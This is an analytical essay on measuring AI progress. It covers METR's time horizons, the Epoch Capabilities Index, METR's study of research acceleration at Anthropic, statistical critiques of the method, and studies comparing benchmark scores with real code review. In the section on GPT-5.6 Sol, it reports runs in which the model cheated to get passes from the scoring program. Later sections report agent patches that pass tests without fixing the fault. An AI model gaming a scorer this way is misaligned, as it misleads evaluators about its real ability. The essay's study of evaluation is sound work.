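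On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person at least 16 hours, and none takes more than 30. METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for the model, which belongs to a class of Anthropic models larger than Opus. The horizon could be shorter, since the interval starts at 8.5 hours.

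To see why this matters, suppose a model passes a share $p$ of the tasks that take a person $t$ hours. Rearranging METR's curve, with slope $b$, gives the 50% horizon:

$$h = t \cdot 2^{\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/b}$$

The table applies this to the five longest tasks, treating all of them as 16 hours long and using GPT-5's slope of 0.565.

| Long tasks passed | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
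| 2 of 5 | 40% | 10 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 26 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 88 hours |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | No finite value |

One more success raises the estimate from 26 hours to 88. METR's actual calculation also uses the other 223 tasks, which limits such swings. Even so, when METR tested its estimate for Opus 4.6 in March, leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the model's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other models changed by 5% to 10%.

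The difference came almost entirely from a handful of RE-Bench tasks, which added almost five hours to the estimate. All of these tasks are public. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on three of them, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25% and 50% of its runs. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems in general.

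Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon, as the penalty error did. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model was now passing more tasks. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Fitting other reasonable types of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

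The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too, because METR (2026) estimated most of them instead of timing people doing them. Where METR had both an estimate and a measured time, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measurement.

Errors of that size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. If many tasks take ten hours and researchers' estimates range from 3 to 40, the tasks listed at 30 or 40 hours will mostly be overestimates, and a model that passes them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. One attempt to correct for this lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR's exclusion of failed human attempts has the opposite effect.

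METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these decisions, and the published interval already accounts for it. That choice moves the horizons of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 together, so one model could still be better than the other even though their intervals overlap almost completely.

In May the chart also lacked time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3, all of which were already public. METR has limited staff and publishes only estimates it is confident in, so it asks readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

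### GPT-5.6 Sol and how to count cheating runs

In a report dated 26 June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, leave it out, or accept the pass that the scoring program awarded. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeds honestly in three runs, cheats in three and fails in four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 43% (three out of seven) if the evaluator leaves them out, and 60% if they count as passes. The model's estimated time horizon is also shortest under the first method and longest under the third.

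Counting the cheating runs as failures understates the model's ability if it could have done some of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out assumes the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others, which overstates its ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. Counting them as passes measures how well the model can satisfy a scoring program, which a time horizon isn't supposed to measure.

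The highest of the three values is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or more than a year's progress at any recent estimate of the pace. The two higher values are far beyond the longest task in the suite, so they depend on the shape of the curve where METR has no data.

The lowest value may be too low. It would make GPT-5.6 Sol slightly worse than Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Yet Sol solved 96% of SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests, compared with 78% for Opus 4.6, though memorization of the tasks may explain part of that gap. The results suggest that Sol's horizon was at least about 11 hours and that TH1.1 could not measure how much longer it was.

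### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, introduced TH2, which has longer tasks meant to measure models beyond the range of the earlier tests. According to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the longest time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth a year. Whether that is faster than before depends on the comparison. METR's original paper gave a doubling time of seven months. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that its chart showed a doubling every four months, which would make the new figure a slight acceleration, but four months is closer to the January 2026 estimate for models released since 2023.

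A doubling time of 110 days is slower than the January estimate of 89 days on TH1.1 for models released since 2024, and about the same as the 109 days estimated on TH1.0.

GPT-6 Astra's horizon gives another rough check. The table starts from five hours in late November 2025, about the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, and projects it forward to early September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Expected horizon in early September 2026 |
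|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, TH1.1 | 45 hours |
| 110 days | November 2026 update | 30 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, TH1.1 | 22 hours |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 14 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, which fits the two faster lines best. Astra therefore seems to have continued the pace of 2024 and 2025, well above the long-run trend, with no clear further acceleration. This conclusion is rough because "about a working week" is imprecise and the starting point comes from the older tasks.

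Human completion times are also harder to obtain for longer tasks. If METR hired three people to attempt each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours, it would have to pay for 3,600 hours of skilled work, and some of the people would fail or give up. The alternative is to rely more on estimates, which were already a weak point of TH1.1. TH2 extends the range of the measure, but the lengths of its longest tasks may still be quite uncertain.

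### Tasks that call for judgement

The November update also included tasks that no program can mark as passed or failed. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Accounts differ on how good the AI-designed evaluations were. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, writes that METR's employees considered none of them useful. Faisal's article similarly says that no model cleared the bar. But Newsroom America also quotes METR describing recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

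METR's wording is the better guide. It describes models that have just reached an acceptable standard, after falling well short of it a year earlier. The other claim could still be true if METR's staff thought a design was competent but did not want to use it, just as a journal may reject a sound paper.

These results rest on the opinions of METR's own researchers, who know the subject well but may share the same tastes. The scale also has no unit, so although moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is progress, nobody can turn it into a doubling time or say when the models will match an expert. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.

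The gap between the two kinds of task would be expected if reinforcement learning drove much of the recent progress, since it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Kapoor, who worked on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks and welcomed METR's decision to include them. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that company data on real work contradict extrapolations from METR's chart.

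### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons can't show whether progress sped up in 2026, because one task set became too easy for the best models and METR then switched to another. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids part of that problem by combining dozens of benchmarks into one number. A model doesn't have to take every test, and new tests can be added as old ones become too easy.

Epoch AI assumes that each model has an ability $c$, and that each benchmark has a difficulty $d$ and a slope $a$, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The predicted score is

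$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(c-d)}}$$

Epoch then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the recorded scores. The points have no natural unit, so Epoch fixes the scale by convention, with GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 150 points scores 50%, one at 164 scores 80%, and one at 178 scores 94%. Each gain of 14 points multiplies the odds of success by about four. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty, so if models gain points at a steady rate, their time horizons double at regular intervals. If progress accelerated, models would gain more points per year.

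A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 and an estimate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 from OpenAI's internal version of the index. The second figure is 17% higher, but it covers a different period and may use different benchmarks. On this evidence, the pace of the best models across the industry may have risen a little, but it has not doubled.

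Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to using any such scale to measure speed. Showing that the pace of progress has doubled requires a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If points above 150 represented smaller real gains than points below 150, the line could become steeper there even if progress were constant.

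The objection is sound, though it is weaker against a sudden change than a gradual one. A distorted scale should affect every company's models at the same score, so it is an unlikely cause if one company's trend line bends at a certain date while the others pass through the same range without bending.

### METR's study at Anthropic

METR's study at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, as measured by AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, estimates from METR's graph that the new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 before. The earlier rate is close to Epoch's figure for the whole industry, if points on the two indexes are comparable.

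Anthropic had asked METR to check a claim in its August risk report. Rodriguez's article *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, based on a podcast about recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of its own successors), explains that Anthropic had set a threshold for extra precautions, to be reached when AI sped up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic did not believe its models had done so.

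METR's access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and staff numbers, spending on agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews, according to its own list, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Three of the unreleased models were better than any the public could use. The Indian Express reports that their training finished between July and October 2026.

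Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. This range is wider than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the benchmark trend because METR also weighed evidence that is harder to quantify. Progress in the comparison period was already fast, since the period began around the time of the 2024 speed-up.

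The researchers also asked staff how much AI helped them. On average, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The answers came partly from informal polls, and METR considers them hard to interpret.

A 12-fold gain for individuals can be consistent with a doubling for the company. Suppose AI makes a share $f$ of the research work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, and the two parts can't overlap. The overall speed-up is then

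$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12}$$

which equals 1.9 when $f$ is about 0.52. If nearly half the work still took as long as before, even an infinitely fast AI could not raise the overall speed above about 2.1 times the old one. This is why METR looked for bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. It saw no evidence of one that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in that assessment.

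Rodriguez gives METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and other causes alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. Anthropic redacted most of METR's strongest evidence and the analysis of bottlenecks, saying this protected information that could help its competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

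Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". It also mentions critics who doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on the company's cooperation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence suggested Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

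### A jump, a faster trend or larger inputs

According to thezvi, the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit either an acceleration or a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with the same pace before and after. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation harder to defend.

dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and thinks a combination fits well. In that version, scores jump when Mythos arrives and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before, or about 25 points a year instead of 29. The data points may also be less independent than they look. Two of the internal scores share dates with public models and are only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, so dprkay suspects that they come from later stages of the same models.

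The difference matters for forecasts because a larger model can raise scores once, but repeating the jump requires another increase in size, while a steeper trend adds more every month for as long as it lasts. Under both readings, scores rose faster after October 2025. Given how few models there are, the jump plus a smaller change in pace seems at least as plausible as a doubling of the pace.

Another explanation is larger inputs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano replied to the METR study that growing inputs may explain much of the acceleration. AI companies have been adding staff, computing power and money at the same time as they have been using better models. A simple model from the economics of research shows how this could work:

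$$\text{pace of progress} = A \times (\text{inputs})^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the productivity of research and $\lambda$ measures how much extra inputs help. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, quadrupling the inputs doubles the pace even if $A$ stays the same. An outsider who saw only the benchmark scores might wrongly conclude that research had become twice as productive.

METR's findings rule out only part of this explanation. METR had excluded faster growth in training computation and, according to Rodriguez, it thought a hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for a year. However, companies also use computing power for experiments and for running the agents that help their researchers.

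That last input is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% from September. The heaviest users used $23,000 or more a day, about twice the amount a month earlier. These are OpenAI's figures, not Anthropic's, but they show how much computation can go into research without appearing in training figures.

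Spending on agents fits both explanations, because an agent is AI help that the company pays for. If better agents make each dollar of research go further, each generation of models could speed up work on the next one, even on a fixed budget. But if most of the gain came from buying more agent time, the pace would depend on budgets continuing to rise. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic's spending on experiments and agents grew along with its benchmark scores.

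## Objections to the time-horizon measure and the replies

Much of the evidence on how fast agents have improved comes from METR's time horizons. Critics argue that METR timed unrepresentative people on unrealistic tasks, that it fitted the wrong curve, that hours are a poor unit of ability, and that a 50% success rate is too low a bar.

### The tasks and the people METR timed

Witkin makes the harshest case in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart has too many flaws to support any meaningful conclusion. His first objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. In METR's original data, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. But those models date from early 2025 or before, and scores on the messier half had risen as fast as scores on the tidier half, though even the messier tasks in METR's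 suite were only mildly messy.

In METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa concedes that developers can train models on anything a program can mark. A test made of such tasks will therefore overstate the models' abilities unless its tasks are more realistic than the developers' own, which is hard to achieve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell within the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models at the time, and that most of these were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning exercises, which OpenAI openly trains its coding models to do.

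Witkin also suspects models had seen many of the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the first time-horizon suite and found that 21 of those 35 had public solutions or consisted of public tasks. METR later counted 34 public tasks among the 228 in TH1.1. Leaving them out made little difference to most models' horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the main exception. This answers part of the objection well, but METR's count may not include every task Witkin flagged.

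Witkin is most critical of the human completion times. METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and used 286 successful attempts on the 97 HCAST tasks in the suite, or about three per task. It paid them by the hour, which he calls the worst possible way to pay people whose speed you want to measure. He thinks most people earned more by going slowly, despite the bonuses for success and speed.

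The incentive to work slowly is weaker than Witkin suggests. Suppose three people on $80 an hour attempt a task that takes three hours on average. Under the bonus rules he describes, each gets $120 for succeeding and the fastest gets another $240. Working an hour longer than necessary earns a person $80 but may cost them a one-in-three chance of $240, worth $80 on average. If another task is waiting, spending that hour on it earns the same wage plus a chance at new bonuses. METR worried instead that the pay scheme led people to give up too early.

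Filan raised a different worry about the timing in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview recorded in September 2025. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a few minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can do the second. Timing only those who succeed hides that difference. David Rein of METR replied that the aim is to leave expertise out, because other tests already measure it and models do well on them. METR was trying to capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires, which might explain why a model that solves olympiad maths problems can struggle to book a flight. That choice is defensible, but it means readers can infer little from a long horizon about how rare the necessary skill is.

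If every human time were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven. An expert can't finish a short task in much less than the listed time but might finish a long one in a fraction of it, so correcting the times would flatten the trend. Kwa replies that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even errors that grow with length would make little difference.

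A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks really take a fifth of the listed time and the shortest are right, 11 doublings remain, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 8.5. If the error is 18-fold, the largest gap METR found between its contractors and its own engineers, the doubling time becomes about 10 months. The error could also make the measured trend too shallow, since knowing a project probably saves proportionally more time on short tasks.

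The recent acceleration is less certain. The time horizon doubled only six times between GPT-4o (5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), so if the lengths of the long tasks were overestimated fivefold, the doubling time over that period would be about 150 days, not 93. Kwa mentions that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem with the length estimates.

Witkin is also right that METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times. In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging three independent attempts would narrow that to a factor of about 1.8 but wouldn't remove a bias that all three people share.

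In the comments on Witkin's article in Transformer, a reader objected that the chart must contain some signal. Witkin replied that it should not change anyone's mind at all. He conceded that the chart is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, but thought everyone already knew that. He also dismissed similar trends on other benchmarks, because many rely on guessed times and developers train for them too.

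His point about the other benchmarks is fair, but "zero" is an overstatement. Between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon grew from 2 seconds to 12 hours, a factor of more than 20,000. An 18-fold error in the human times would still leave a factor of 1,200. The remaining objection is that a different group of people would have given somewhat different hours.

### The curve

METR's estimates also depend on the curve it fits to the passes and failures. Most of the other curves Barry tried gave shorter 50% horizons for recent models.

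He also tried to remove the effect of noisy task times. The errors are unknown and can't be subtracted directly, so he added more noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table shows his results for Claude Opus 4.6. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats a model's failure like a death.

| Method | All 228 tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
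| Standard curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min |
| Standard curve, noise removed | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Same slope for every model, noise removed | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull curve, noise removed | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

Barry warns against relying on the exact numbers. Adding as much noise as he thought the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. All the results still fall within METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours, though the lowest are near the bottom. Going from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes 1.2 doublings, which is less than five months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The choice of method therefore matters a great deal when estimating what one model can do, but much less when estimating the trend.

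In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks.

Their main tool is item-response theory, which exam boards use to score pupils who answer questions of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies it to whole benchmarks, while Nguyen and Fithian give each of METR's tasks its own difficulty:

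$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\theta$$

In this formula, $p$ is the chance of success, $\alpha$ is the model's ability, $\theta$ is the task's difficulty, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the gap between ability and difficulty affects that chance. Difficulty is a function $f$ of the time a human needs for the task, with some random variation because tasks of the same length are not equally hard.

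METR's method in effect makes $f$ a straight line on a logarithmic scale of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces that join smoothly. They let the curve's slope vary but did not let the curve fall.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. So raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less extra ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's curve with GPT-5's slope, a model that passes half of 3-minute tasks would pass 13% of 30-minute tasks. If the two lengths are nearly equally hard, it would pass almost half of the 30-minute tasks too.

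Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch. One plausible cause is that people spent much of their time on the short tasks reading instructions, which would weaken the link between how long a task took and how hard it was.

To check that the curve was not just fitting noise, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them from the rest. Their two versions of the curve were more accurate than a straight-line fit on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals, but for the strongest models the old and new curves are nearly the same.

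They also rescaled the models' abilities, $\alpha$, to fit METR's axis and found that these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than their own improved horizons did. So METR's chart seems to track a general ability to pass its tasks very well, even where its conversion to human minutes is off. The flat stretch also can't have produced the faster growth after 2024 on METR's chart, because the abilities show the same rise.

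Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential trend. They warn that the curve relating task difficulty to human time might have another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours, and that a method that assumes a straight line would not detect this. The warning applies to TH2, which includes tasks longer than 30 hours, and to *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses METR's data and a straight line to convert AI difficulty into human time on other suites, including SWE-bench Verified. Where the curve is flat, one level of difficulty could correspond to anything from 2 to 30 minutes.

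*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of maths and programming puzzles. Replacing METR's curve with one in which the chance of success decays steadily with the time humans take gave nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size. The study recommends reading horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model, which is good advice for METR's figures too.

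### The units

Lewis's objection to benchmark indexes, that equal steps on the scale may not be equal improvements, applies to hours too. It would apply even if METR had timed the right people and fitted the perfect curve. For time horizons, he suggests a specific reason why the curve might bend upwards. The time people need may multiply as tasks get steadily harder:

$$\text{human time} = c \times 2^{\,\text{difficulty} - \text{skill}}$$

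If each extra unit of difficulty doubles the time a person needs for a task, a model that gains one unit of ability a year will double its time horizon every year. The horizon would then grow exponentially because of how human completion times rise with difficulty, even though the model's ability grew at a steady rate.

Hours also give strange results if they are read literally as a scale of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes, so a small version update would count as a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

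An invented example shows how much the choice of axis matters. Models A to D are released one year apart. The last column uses METR's formula, with GPT-5's slope, to convert each model's time horizon into the share of four-hour tasks it would pass.

| Model | Horizon in hours | Doublings above one hour | Four-hour tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 24% |
| B | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| C | 16 | 4 | 76% |
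| D | 64 | 6 | 91% |

Progress across the same four models speeds up in the first column, is steady in the second and slows down in the third, though D is best and A is worst in all three. The choice of axis also changes forecasts that simply repeat the last year's gain. Another 48 hours would give the next model a horizon of 112 hours, while another two doublings would give it 256 hours.

The best reply is that hours are meaningful outside the test. An employer who wants to know when agents will be able to do week-long tasks needs task length measured in hours, and the length of the tasks that models pass half the time did grow exponentially. That claim doesn't depend on whether "ability" has a natural unit. METR also had a reason to extend the straight line on the logarithmic axis, since the line fitted six years of data better than the alternatives METR tried. But Lewis's objection does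 show that "AI is getting exponentially smarter" doesn't follow from "horizons grow exponentially".

The mix of tasks in METR's suite also weakens claims that progress has accelerated. Lewis notes that the suite combines very short, single-step tasks with longer ones. Because small gains in reliability per step matter more on long tasks, a model improving at a constant rate would seem to improve faster once it had mastered the short ones. He finds a bend in the trend at about the point where the short tasks run out, and thinks the 2024 jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index may have a similar cause, because many new reasoning benchmarks appeared then.

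This explanation is plausible but untested. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis can't settle it, because their main formula uses the same $\beta$ for every task. A better check would let $\beta$ vary by task, so that some tasks could separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. Barry lists that change among those he had not tried.

### The 50% bar and the cost of long runs

Critics object to calling a task "doable" when the agent fails half the time, since an employee with that record would not keep most jobs. Kwa agrees that a time horizon doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. He adds that doubling the horizon does not halve the human effort, because even if the agent needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated to fix.

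METR uses the low bar for practical reasons. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and a model that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of them. If each range covers a fourfold increase in length, going from one second to 30 hours takes eight or nine ranges, or roughly 2,500 tasks, compared with 228 in TH1.1. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no model could score 99% and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

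Using the 80% horizon instead does not easily avoid these problems. METR calculates it from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so a model that does better on long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. Analysts also disagree about whether the published figures are too high or too low. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too high, because METR does not model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Barry's alternative curves gave higher 80% horizons, in some cases double the published ones. The two analyses partly measure different things, since success on a typical task of a given length differs from average success across all tasks of that length. Until someone reconciles them, the 80% figures are less trustworthy than the 50% figures.

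Whether 50% is useful depends on how hard the results are to check. Suppose a person gives an agent a task that would take the person $T$ hours, spends $k$ hours checking the result and redoes the task from scratch if it is wrong. The agent succeeds with probability $p$, and running it costs as much as $r$ hours of the person's pay. Delegating saves money if

$$k + r < pT$$

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, using it saves money only if running it and checking its work cost less than four hours of the person's pay. If the run costs a tenth of the person's pay for the task, 3.2 hours remain for checking. That is plenty of time to check a program with good tests, but perhaps not a legal opinion.

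A longer time horizon could be worth less than it seems if long runs are expensive. When an agent succeeds half the time, a run that costs half of a person's pay for the task leaves no savings to cover checking the work. Filan gave the example of an agent that can do a month of work but costs more than hiring someone. Rein said that METR was then limiting runs to about 8 million tokens, which cost at most a tenth of what a qualified person would charge, even on the longer tasks. He expected very long tasks to become expensive and thought METR would then need to report success and cost together.

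METR's 2025 numbers do not depend on unaffordable runs, but the same may not be true for every kind of work. Later costs on other test suites have been high, such as about $350 per completed task on OSWorld 2.0.

### The claims that survive

The large gaps between models on METR's chart are real. No plausible error in the human completion times or the fitted curve would erase the difference between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and changing the axis would not alter their order. Differences between neighbouring models are less certain, because one model's estimate can change by a factor of two when METR changes the method or a handful of tasks.

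The length of software-like tasks that models complete half the time, counting only tasks a program can mark, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. It doubled about every seven months by METR's figures, or perhaps every ten if the lengths of the longest tasks are badly overestimated. Growth has probably been faster since 2024, but the evidence for this comes from long tasks whose lengths METR mostly estimated, and from a task suite that may exaggerate the acceleration.

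## 2025–2026: test scores compared with real work

Most agent benchmarks, including the tasks behind METR's time horizons, count a task as done when a scoring program passes it, though the work may not satisfy the person who wanted it. Since 2025, researchers have asked software maintainers to review agents' code, timed developers with and without AI, and had experts judge finished projects. AI companies have also begun to publish how often agents complete tasks requested by their own staff. Agents usually look worse on these measures than on tests, but it is harder to establish whether they are also improving more slowly.

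### Code that passes the tests

In August 2025, METR published a comparison of automatic scoring and human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. It passed the tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers thought none of the passing work was ready to merge into the projects. Because there were only about seven passes, the true acceptance rate for passing work could still be as high as about a third.

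METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger test ("PR" is short for pull request). Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests reject good work, and found that they did in only 1 of 27 tasks.

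Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without saying who wrote each patch. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On this scale, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

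Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the reported fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 produced many fewer outright failures and more patches whose only fault was poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models.

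METR does not consider the gap a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR also expects better prompting to remove many of the problems. However, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, even though real projects usually require them.

In the study's main estimate, test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but that result depends heavily on what goes into the calculation.

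| Included in the calculation | Extra yearly gain in test scores | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models and three projects | 9.6 points | 5.5 |
| The same, without the 68% adjustment | 15.5 points | 4.6 |
| Only models that led when they came out | 4.1 points | 12.1 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 points | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 points | 10.0 |

In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for slower growth in merge rates overall weak, which seems right. All three projects, however, showed a gap between merge rates and test scores.

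The gap between test scores and real work may be wider for larger changes. The human patches in the 2026 sample changed about 17 lines on average, while those for the 18 earlier tasks changed more than 500. Reviewers accepted about half of the agents' work in the 2026 sample and none of it in the earlier tasks, but the two studies used different reviewers, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

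### The developer trial and its follow-up

Even code that a maintainer would reject can save time if it is quick to fix. METR measured AI's effect on working time more directly in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

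METR repeated the experiment with newer models and wrote in its early 2026 progress report that they now speed developers up materially. It doesn't trust the size of the new estimate, because some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. They expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut four of them to 20 minutes each and leave the rest unchanged. Using AI would save 27% of the total time. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

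Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. A developer who works on three two-hour tasks at the same time might finish them all in three hours. A trial that times each task separately would show each one taking 50% longer than usual, even though the developer did six hours of work in three.

Both problems make the measured speed-up too small, so the true one was probably larger. The 19% slowdown still seems a fair measurement for people using early 2025 tools on code they knew very well, but it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

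### Suites built from people's jobs

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company that has its own websites and in which language models play the colleagues. Its 175 tasks include programming, managing projects, screening job applicants and filling in financial forms. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks in the first version of the paper and 30% in the 2025 update.

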